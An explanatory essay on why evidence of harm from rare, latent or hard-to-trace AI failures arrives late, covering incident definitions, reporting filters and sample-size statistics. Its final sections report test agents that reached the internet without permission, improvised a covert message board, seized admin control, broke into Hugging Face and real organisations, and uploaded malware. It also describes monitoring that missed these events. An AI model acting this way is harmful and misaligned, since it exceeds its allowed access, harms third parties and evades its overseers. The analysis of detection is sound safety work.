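# Why evidence of harm arrives late for rare and latent AI failures

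## What counts as evidence of harm?

Many rules for artificial intelligence (AI) apply only after something has gone wrong. Before a company has to report an accident, a court awards damages, or a regulator orders a product off the market, somebody must show that harm occurred and that an AI system contributed to it. A *harm-evidence regime* is a set of rules under which observed and documented harm triggers action. Such a regime suits failures that hurt people quickly and visibly. There is much less evidence to act on when a failure is rare, when a fault goes unnoticed for years before it hurts anyone, or when something else could just as easily have caused the harm.

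### Failures, incidents and near misses

A failure is a system doing something contrary to its intended task or to what people could reasonably expect of it. Harm is damage that someone or something suffers, such as injury, lost money, a ruined reputation, or a denied right. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer has failed, but it harms no one if nobody relies on the answer. A fraudster who uses a deepfake does harm, even though the tool may have worked exactly as its makers intended. The AI Incident Database is a public archive that contributors fill mainly with news reports. Its rulebook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), includes the fraud in the archive's collection of incidents but excludes the chatbot's error.

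Several later proposals build on a definition published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The definition of an AI *hazard* is the same, except that the event "could plausibly lead" to such harm. The OECD therefore counts a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not, as a hazard.

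The AI Incident Database counts "near harm" as an incident. Atherton and McGregor define near harm as a case where the system helped set up a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, but something outside the system stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because the safeguard was built in. When a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, the database classifies the event as an incident, while the OECD classifies it as a hazard. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents, and they found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

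The narrower sense matters for a regime that requires evidence of harm before it acts, because such a regime can't act on a near miss. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", a category that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes as defined mainly by harm that has already happened.

A database entry is also weaker evidence than it may look. Atherton and McGregor's editors record public allegations and do not rule on whether they are true. They apply a "but-for" test, which excludes a case if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Passing this test does not establish that the system was the only cause or that anyone broke the law.

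### Counts and exposure

To judge how dangerous a system is, we need to know its *exposure* as well as the number of incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", such as miles driven, decisions made or conversations held. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, which can fall even when the number of incidents rises.

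In a case study, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations people in the United States had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. From 2024 to 2025, the total rose from about 4 million conversations to 12 million, and the number with bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. These figures are rough because they extend OpenAI's published numbers for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, only 58.6% of the results supported the reading that exposure had grown while the rate of harm had not.

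Nobody has settled how to count incidents, either. If one model harms many people slightly, or the same fault recurs in many places, that could count as one incident or thousands. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

### Rare, latent and hard to trace

People often run together three properties that delay evidence for different reasons.

A failure is *rare* when its *base rate*, the number of times it happens per unit of exposure, is low. Self-harm after a chatbot's bad advice is an example. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Only some of those conversations go badly, and fewer still end in injury. A failure that is rare per user can still happen many times in total when a system has many users. ChatGPT had approximately 850 million weekly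 users by December 2025, and 0.15% of them is nearly 1.3 million people.

A failure is *latent* when the fault is already present but has produced no visible harm. For example, an AI tool may write a program that works but has a security hole, and nothing happens until an attacker finds it. The *Vibe Security Radar*, run by Georgia Tech's security laboratory SSLab, lists 78 published vulnerabilities that its researchers traced to AI-written code between May 2025 and March 2026, including 43 of high or critical severity. One, in a program called MyTube, let someone who had not logged in gain administrator rights by registering a passkey. A listing does not show that anyone exploited the flaw.

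A harm is *hard to trace* when it has other possible causes. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out suspect applications for childcare benefit. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality. A parent under suspicion could hardly tell from outside whether the cause was nationality, another indicator, or an ordinary mistake on the form.

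A failure can be rare, latent or hard to trace without being the other two. A fatal robotaxi collision is rare, but the harm is immediate and investigators can examine the vehicle. More use reveals a rare failure sooner. More use helps reveal a hard-to-trace harm only if someone also compares the people affected with similar people who were not. A latent fault may stay hidden, however much the system is used, until its trigger occurs.

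The study of latent faults is older than modern AI. In *Human error*, the psychologist Reason (2000), writing about hospitals, separated *active failures* from *latent conditions*. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with a system, and their effects are usually immediate and short-lived. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems, which set off the explosion. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. They may be design defects, alarms that nobody trusts, or understaffing that makes a slip more likely. Reason compares them to pathogens in a body, which can lie dormant for many years until they combine with an active failure and a local trigger. He pictures a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and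 shifting. Harm usually gets through only when the holes in many slices line up.

On this account, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because it may mean only that the holes have not lined up yet. Reason adds that the exact form of an active failure is often hard to foresee, but people can find and repair a latent condition before anybody gets hurt. A regime that waits for harm does not require them to do so. However, Reason also thinks latent conditions are inevitable in any system. Finding one does not show how much harm it would have caused, so a regulator who treated every latent condition as grounds for action would have no way to prioritize among them.

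### Six filters between a harm and the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through before it becomes public evidence: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

*Detection* means that people can notice this kind of harm. Companies use automated monitors, but Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. When the effects are spread thinly over many people, the provider may see nothing until someone affected complains.

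*Attribution* means recognising the harm as an AI failure. The Georgia Tech project probably misses many cases at this step. By 20 March 2026, its team had confirmed 74 cases out of 43,849 security advisories. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, described that count as a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. The software project OpenClaw alone had more than 300 advisories and looked heavily AI-written, but the team could confirm only about 20 because most traces of the AI tools had disappeared from its code.

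*Recording* requires that somebody makes a record and that it survives. Logs of what a user typed, or what an autonomous agent did at each step, may never exist in a form an investigator can use. *Disclosure* requires that the record reaches someone willing to report it. Companies have reasons to avoid this, and governments sometimes block it, as when they keep terrorism cases quiet for national security reasons.

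What a database *captures* depends on how it finds its material. The OECD's monitor gathers cases automatically from news outlets, and *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that these are likely only a subset of cases worldwide. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, and 123 named contributors account for 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

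*Scope* is whether a report fits the database's definition. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes its own definition as "eventy", meaning that something identifiable has to have happened. A study that shows a pattern of harm across a population, without particular cases, goes into the AI Incident Database as an "issue" rather than an incident. The OECD's wording is broader, since Perset and Aranda chose "series of events" partly so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. But a harm that builds up this way still has to make the news before the OECD's monitor can find it.

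Suppose that half of all cases pass each filter, counting at every stage only the cases that got through the previous one. The share that reaches the record is then

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%,

or about 16 harms in every 1,000. The one-half is an illustration; Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates. What the arithmetic does show is how quickly modest differences multiply. If the pass rate at every filter rose from 50% to 60%, perhaps because journalists had become more interested in AI, the recorded share would go from 1.6% to 4.7%. The database would hold three times as many incidents with no change in the amount of harm. Or take two equally common harms, a conspicuous one that passes each filter 90% of the time and an obscure one that passes 30% of the time. About 53% of the conspicuous cases reach the record and 0.07% of the obscure ones, a ratio of 729 to 1.

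Regulators can bypass the later filters by taking confidential reports or opening their own inquiries. But like journalists, they still need someone to detect the harm and attribute it to an AI system, and they need the records to survive.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, harms are most easily recognised as evidence when they are sudden, dramatic, novel and plainly caused by AI, and when they happen to individuals who speak English and have the means to make themselves heard. For example, a chatbot in the United States produces something shocking, the exchange spreads online, and the company issues a statement. Algorithmic bias exposed through lawsuits is moderately easy to recognise. As an example of the hardest harms to recognise, they imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist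 writes about it, and the system eventually goes out of use before anyone identifies the pattern.

Researchers who work with the databases describe the same skew as a known limitation of their data, but they did not measure it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a discrete event to report. Its accounts all come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none come from children. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and company disclosures about such risks, adds that reliance on media coverage skews the record towards large, English-speaking AI companies.

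### The timeline of delays

Even the harms that become known take time to do so. The *detection lag* is the time between a failure and someone noticing it. The *disclosure lag* is the time from then until the people affected, a regulator or the public hear of it. Attribution and official action take further time.

In the Dutch benefits case these intervals added up to years. The tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The authority says its risk model has not used the data since October 2018, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The last step was *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), in which the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister.

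| Moment | What happens | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Someone builds a flaw into the system or leaves one there | 2013: the risk model goes into use |
| Harm | The flaw first hurts somebody | The following years: second nationality affects parents' chances of an allowance |
| Detection | Someone notices | Probably by October 2018, when the model stops using nationality |
| Attribution | Someone establishes the system's part in the harm | By July 2020: the regulator finds the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory |
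| Disclosure | Those affected, a regulator or the public learn of it | By July 2020: the regulator publishes its report |
| Regulatory action | An authority imposes a penalty or a remedy | 25 November 2021: fines totalling €2.75 million |

The regulator's finding came about seven years after the model went into use, and the fines came three years after the model stopped using nationality, too late to protect any parent from its effects. A staff shortage caused part of the delay. In early 2021, three weeks after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair, the IAPP reported that the regulator had too few staff to finish its investigation in time to issue a fine.

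The order of these moments varies. Security researchers often detect a flaw and trace it to an AI tool before it has hurt anyone, while a newspaper may report a harm long before anyone links it to a system. Databases can also make the delay look shorter than it was. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to date an incident by the harmful event or, in a continuing episode, by the first known harm. If neither date is known, editors use the date of a lawsuit, complaint or investigation, and failing that, the date of the first public report. A slow harm with no clear beginning can therefore be dated years after it began.

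## How many uses without an accident show that a system is safe?

Rare failures would leave little evidence even if every harm were recorded on the day it happened. A record with no accidents may mean that the system is safe, or that people have not used it enough yet for a failure to occur. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI harms into six phases and describes the first, in which nobody has observed an incident, as "absence of evidence" rather than "evidence of absence". That warning is sensible, but a clean record is still some evidence of safety, and statistics can be used to estimate how much from the number of uses.

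### The rule of three

Take a system that fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, where p never changes and one use has no effect on the next. The chance of n uses without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If the probability p of a failure on each use is one in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in a million uses is about e⁻¹, or 37%.

To find what a clean record rules out, we look for the failure rates that would make such a record surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and so

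p ≈ 3/n.

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n uses with no failure is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone doesn't show that. A chatbot that gets through a million test conversations without a serious failure could still fail three times in a million. At that rate, 850 million conversations a week, one for each of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025, would produce about 2,550 failures.

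Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

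### Noticing that a rate has doubled

Evaluators often want to know whether a system has become more dangerous than it was, or is more dangerous than whatever it replaced. A statistical test for this can raise a false alarm or miss a real increase in risk. A common compromise is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and require an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, which statisticians call 80% *power*.

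A doubled rate roughly meets that standard once the usual rate would produce about nine events. At the usual rate, 15 or more events would then occur only 4% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable alarm level. At twice that rate, the expected count is 18, and the count would reach 15 about 79% of the time. If the usual rate would produce only three events, the alarm level has to be seven, and a doubled rate would reach it just 39% of the time.

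If the usual rate is one death per 100 million miles, it takes 900 million miles to reach nine expected deaths. (Kalra and Paddock's formula uses an approximation that is less accurate for small counts, and would give about 12 expected deaths and 1.2 billion miles.) Over that 900 million miles, the more dangerous system would cause 18 deaths on average instead of nine. A regulator who waits for statistical proof of the change therefore waits through about nine additional deaths, even with perfect records and no reporting delay.

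### Software that must almost never fail

Decades ago, American guidance for civil airliners asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this strict limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

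Testing cannot confirm extremely low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Engineers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, and they could still infer very little about the rate from one failure.

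Removing bugs as they turn up does not get around this. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, took data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a curve to the trend and extended it. On that projection, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

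Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a period of perfect operation should lead us to expect next. They began with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate λ. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer gives each possible λ a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over those weights gives

P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

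A system that has run for some time without an accident has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without one. After a thousand hours without an accident, the chance of another thousand is one half, and the chance of another hundred thousand is only about 1%.

Few engineers start with no opinion about a system. They know who built it and how, and they may have seen similar products work. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an author on a safety engineers' mailing list objects to Kalra and Paddock on these grounds. Nobody would build a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it drives anywhere, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. The same author concedes that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand, and that strong claims remain hard to prove. Littlewood and Strigini ran into the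 same difficulty when they looked for a source of that earlier confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, their formula puts the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh product falls short.

Faster computers now let engineers simulate very long periods of operation, as Littlewood and Strigini accept in their 20-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). But the simulator and the program that checks the answers may themselves be incorrect. Littlewood and Strigini stand by their basic conclusion but reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers attributed to them, because what testing can establish varies with the system and the money available.

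### What driverless mileage can settle

Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of driving are needed to answer three questions, each for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes. The column headings give human drivers' rate of each per 100 million miles.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
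| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

By 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, less than every figure in the deaths column and most of the others. That project's successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, had reached 271 million driverless miles by September 2026, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That total exceeds every figure in the injury and crash columns and falls just short of the smallest figure for deaths.

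Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show a clear difference from human drivers in injuries. The company compares its cars with human drivers in the areas where it operates, and increases the human injury figures to account for crashes not reported to the police. Over 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 94% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The 94% reduction amounts to 47 fewer crashes, which implies that about 50 were expected at the human rate and three occurred. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap, because the 95% range for a count of three extends only to about nine.

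Those are the company's own calculations, although other researchers can download the data and repeat them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, separately studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a 68% reduction, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Neither study can show how the cars would do elsewhere. The cars in Waymo's data drove only on mapped urban roads, a limit noted by Quartz (2026), and the company's comparison leaves out freeways.

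Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and gives too few miles as the reason. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's published total of 271 million miles, which is so few that even a doubled rate would usually go undetected. If the cars' true death rate were 80% below the national average, an exact test would need about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing that it was lower at all, and a smaller improvement would take more miles to confirm. Waymo's published total grew by about 50 million miles between June and September 2026. At that pace, it would reach 580 million in a year and a half.

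### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

AI agents, which act on computers with little supervision, are harder to assess than driverless cars, for which every mile can be counted and companies must report crashes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a hacking test and broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found these incidents by searching 141,006 test runs.

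Three in 141,006 is about 2.1 per 100,000, with an exact 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. The top of that range is 14 times the bottom. The lower limit comes from an average of 0.62 incidents, which would produce three or more incidents 2.5% of the time. The upper limit comes from an average of 8.77, which would produce three or fewer 2.5% of the time. We divide both averages by 141,006 to get the rates.

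Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the incidents were independent. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's finding that the three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. Counting runs instead of incidents moves the interval to between 1.6 and 9.3 per 100,000. Neither count accounts for the incidents' common origin, which is the deeper problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four happened in tests built by the same partner. The rate of such incidents therefore depends a great deal on how often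 a partner leaves a test environment online, which a hundred thousand more runs in the same environments would do little to measure.

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one fault makes several things fail together. The possibility of such faults also weakens the evidence from a record without incidents. If 100,000 incident-free runs are spread evenly over 100 test environments, and a badly configured environment would expose every run inside it, then the sample size for that kind of fault is 100. By the rule of three, up to 3% of environments could be faulty, which is a thousand times the limit of 3 in 100,000 we would get by counting runs.

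Ten thousand copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Their outputs vary a little at random, but if one copy mishandles an unusual request, the others probably will too. Running 10,000 copies on similar requests without an accident is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than 10,000 independent trials would be.

Using different systems to check one another helps less than we might hope. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If the failures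 were independent across all inputs, both programs would fail together once in a million. Instead, they fail together on a hundredth of the hard inputs, or once in 10,000 inputs overall, which is 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at very low failure rates, because the experiment would take too long.

### What a new version does to the record

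All these calculations also assume that the system stays the same. Developers change AI systems constantly, and each change makes the earlier record less relevant. Littlewood and Strigini considered the mildest case, in which a programmer repairs a single known fault. The repair may introduce a worse fault, and they saw no way to be confident that it had not, except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

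The old version's record is still evidence about the new version to the extent that the two behave alike. After a small repair to a well-understood program, much of that evidence may still apply. Retraining a model can change its response to almost any input, which makes it much harder to tell what has stayed the same. The three incidents that Anthropic first reported involved three different models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and the fourth involved an early version of yet another. An estimate that pools these incidents describes a family of models, and the next model in the family may behave differently.

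Waymo also pools data from different software versions because, it explains, dividing the miles among them would reduce statistical power. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the whole service's effect on road safety, but it cannot show that the latest update is safe. Waymo relies on checks before release for that. To detect a doubled death rate in one version, the company would have to drive it unchanged for 900 million miles, which would take four and a half years at 50 million miles a quarter.

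### When the worst incidents do most of the harm

So far each failure has counted as one event, whatever its size, but some failures may do far more harm than others. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme cases are rare but so large that they account for much of the total. Suppose the smallest incident does one unit of harm, and the chance that an incident does more than x units is x^(−1.1). The average harm per incident is then 11 units, and the worst one in a thousand incidents contribute 53% of the total harm. A record of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of including none of these, in which case its average will be around five units. Most people looking at such a record would conclude that incidents are about half as harmful as they really are. If the 1.1 were lowered to 1 or less, the true average would be infinite, and the average in the record would tend to climb as the record grew.

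Harm from widely used AI models may have a heavier tail than harm from cars. A crash mostly harms the people nearby, but a fault shared by every copy of a model could affect a very large number of users at once. Shared faults therefore make the worst cases bigger as well as making the effective sample smaller.

Leaving out the worst category of harm can also reverse a conclusion. If a new technology killed people but seldom injured them seriously, a comparison of serious injuries alone would make it look safe. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries for this reason.

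### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

At the far end of the scale are events that would end humanity. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that our own history is a misleading guide to such risks, because nobody could look back on a past that contained one. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P, and observers like us exist afterwards with probability Q. Among histories that contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

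PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P) and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q), only 9% of the observers who exist afterwards would find a catastrophe in their past. If Q is zero, none of them would.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that these unobservable histories bias our estimates. The disagreement depends largely on whether our survival counts as evidence. If the risk of extinction had been 50% per century, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting ten centuries. At 1% per century, the chance would have been about 90%. Survival strongly supports the lower figure if we treat it as an observation like any other, but we learn nothing from it if we take it for granted because only survivors can ask the question. The argument matters little for smaller disasters. An AI failure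 that killed thousands of people would leave plenty of witnesses, so if the record contains no such failure, the ordinary limits of sample size apply.

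## How long do AI failures go unnoticed or undisclosed?

After someone detects a failure, the warning can also stall inside the company before disclosure, because staff don't pass it on or nobody acts on it. This problem needs a different remedy from slow detection or late disclosure, and an overall average delay doesn't show how much each of the three contributes.

### From the event to the press report

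Abraham and colleagues measured the delay between incidents in the AI Incident Database and press reports about them. For 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, the average delay was 170 days. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day.

Much of that contrast comes from comparing a mean with a median. The median is the middle delay when all the cases are put in order, so a few very long delays barely change it, but they can raise the mean a great deal. Suppose journalists report eight of ten incidents after one day, the ninth after 12 days and the tenth after 150. The median is one day and the mean is 17 days, the same as the actual figures for deepfakes. For vehicles, Abraham and colleagues fitted a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, and its median is about 17 days. The mean delay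 for vehicle incidents was ten times the mean for deepfakes, and the median delay was about 17 times the median for deepfakes.

When delays are this skewed, the mean also depends on the longest delay the researcher includes. Abraham and colleagues exclude delays of more than five years. On their fitted curve, fewer than 4% of vehicle incidents would take longer than that, but these would account for more than three-quarters of the total delay. Including them would raise the curve's mean from about 110 days to about 490. The curve is only a rough fit, since the actual mean was 170 days even with the cutoff, and 75 incidents are too few to check how well it fits the longest delays.

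Detection probably causes little of the delay for vehicles, because a company usually knows at once that its car has crashed. California gives companies that test autonomous vehicles on its roads ten days to report a collision. Most of the delay probably comes afterwards, before a journalist writes about the crash. Follow-up articles may also lengthen the average, because the 75 incidents had 565 reports. Deepfakes that reach the database are often public from the start, so people can notice them the day they appear. A deepfake whose victim never realizes it is fake produces no report, so it isn't counted in the average.

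### Why the latest months look safest

Delays distort trends as well as averages. Suppose that 100 incidents happen every month. Of these, 20% become public in the same month, 30% in the next month, 30% in the month after that and the last 20% a month later. Someone counting at the end of June would see this:

| Month | Incidents that happened | Known by the end of June | Share normally known by then | Corrected estimate |
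|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| April | 100 | 80 | 80% | 100 |
| May | 100 | 50 | 50% | 100 |
| June | 100 | 20 | 20% | 100 |

The raw count falls by 80% from March to June, although nothing has changed. By the end of July, the June count will have risen to 50, and July will look like the safest month instead.

The last column shows the correction, which epidemiologists call *nowcasting*. They use it to estimate how many people are falling ill now, before all the reports have come in. The method divides each recent count by the share of cases usually known by that point, based on past delays. For June, 20 divided by 0.2 gives 100. Abraham and colleagues multiply their latest month of deepfake incidents by up to five in the same way. Without the correction, their figures would have shown an artificial drop in late 2025.

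Nowcasting works less well when failures are rare. Even with 100 incidents a month, the number known by the end of June could easily range from 12 to 29 by chance, and the corrected estimate, which is five times that number, from 60 to 145. With five incidents a month, we would expect to know of one by the end of the month, but there would be a 37% chance of knowing of none, which would make the corrected estimate zero.

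The method also assumes that new incidents become public as quickly as old ones did, and it requires a choice of how far back to correct. Abraham and colleagues adjust vehicle incident counts for the last six months, but their fitted curve implies that about 18% of incidents would take longer than that to reach the press. The counts for somewhat older months are therefore probably too low as well.

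### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The date of a news report shows little about what a company knew beforehand. For several incidents in 2026, the companies published enough dates to reconstruct some of what they knew. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

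| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission, partly by sharing tips on a message board they have improvised in an internal file service | Around this time, an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
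| July 5 | The file service has stopped working, and responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it | Staff take the service offline, rebuild it and block the routes they have found; tests resume on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
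| July 19 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigate, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Investigators find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI compares notes with Hugging Face, makes the link and tells the company |
| July 21 | | OpenAI tells the public |

Until July 11, the main problem was a failure to escalate. People at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet more than six weeks before the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew" in late May, which was true of one team. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had still not realised by early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. The responders who repaired the file service therefore fixed a security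 hole but did not address the agents' behaviour. The agents were back on the internet on July 8, one day after the tests resumed.

Waiting may also have made the later failure more likely. The model that caused most of the damage had trained during the period when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in this way.

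Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Whether the decision of June 27 was unreasonable depends partly on how many similar alerts the same on-call staff had rightly dismissed. OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This should shorten delays but also interrupt some harmless tests.

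From July 11, the problem was a failure to detect the break-in. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about it until a week after it happened. Agents that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face triggered the July 19 alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems.

Hugging Face was quicker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reports that the company had detected the break-in earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. For a few days, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were, and OpenAI had the agents' logs but didn't know about the break-in. The companies made the connection when OpenAI reported the credentials it had found and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

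OpenAI then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next, so the disclosure lag is one day if we count only from discovering the break-in to announcing it. The earlier warnings took longer to come out. OpenAI staff described the May activity at a security conference on August 5, and the June 27 decision became public on August 26, 60 days later.

### Anthropic's search through old test runs

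No alarm had gone off at Anthropic before it started searching its own test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had gone through 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly three to four months, even though the transcripts had been available throughout. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the tests as they ran, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards, could have revealed the problem sooner.

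Anthropic notified all three affected organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not detected the activity either, so a regulator relying on their complaints would have had nothing to act on.

In one of these incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The library's security system detected the package and removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. The removal did not reveal who had made the package, and Anthropic learned that its own model was responsible only when it searched the test runs.

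Anthropic published its findings on July 30, six days after discovering the incidents. It described them then as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. It concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic said its wish to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis.

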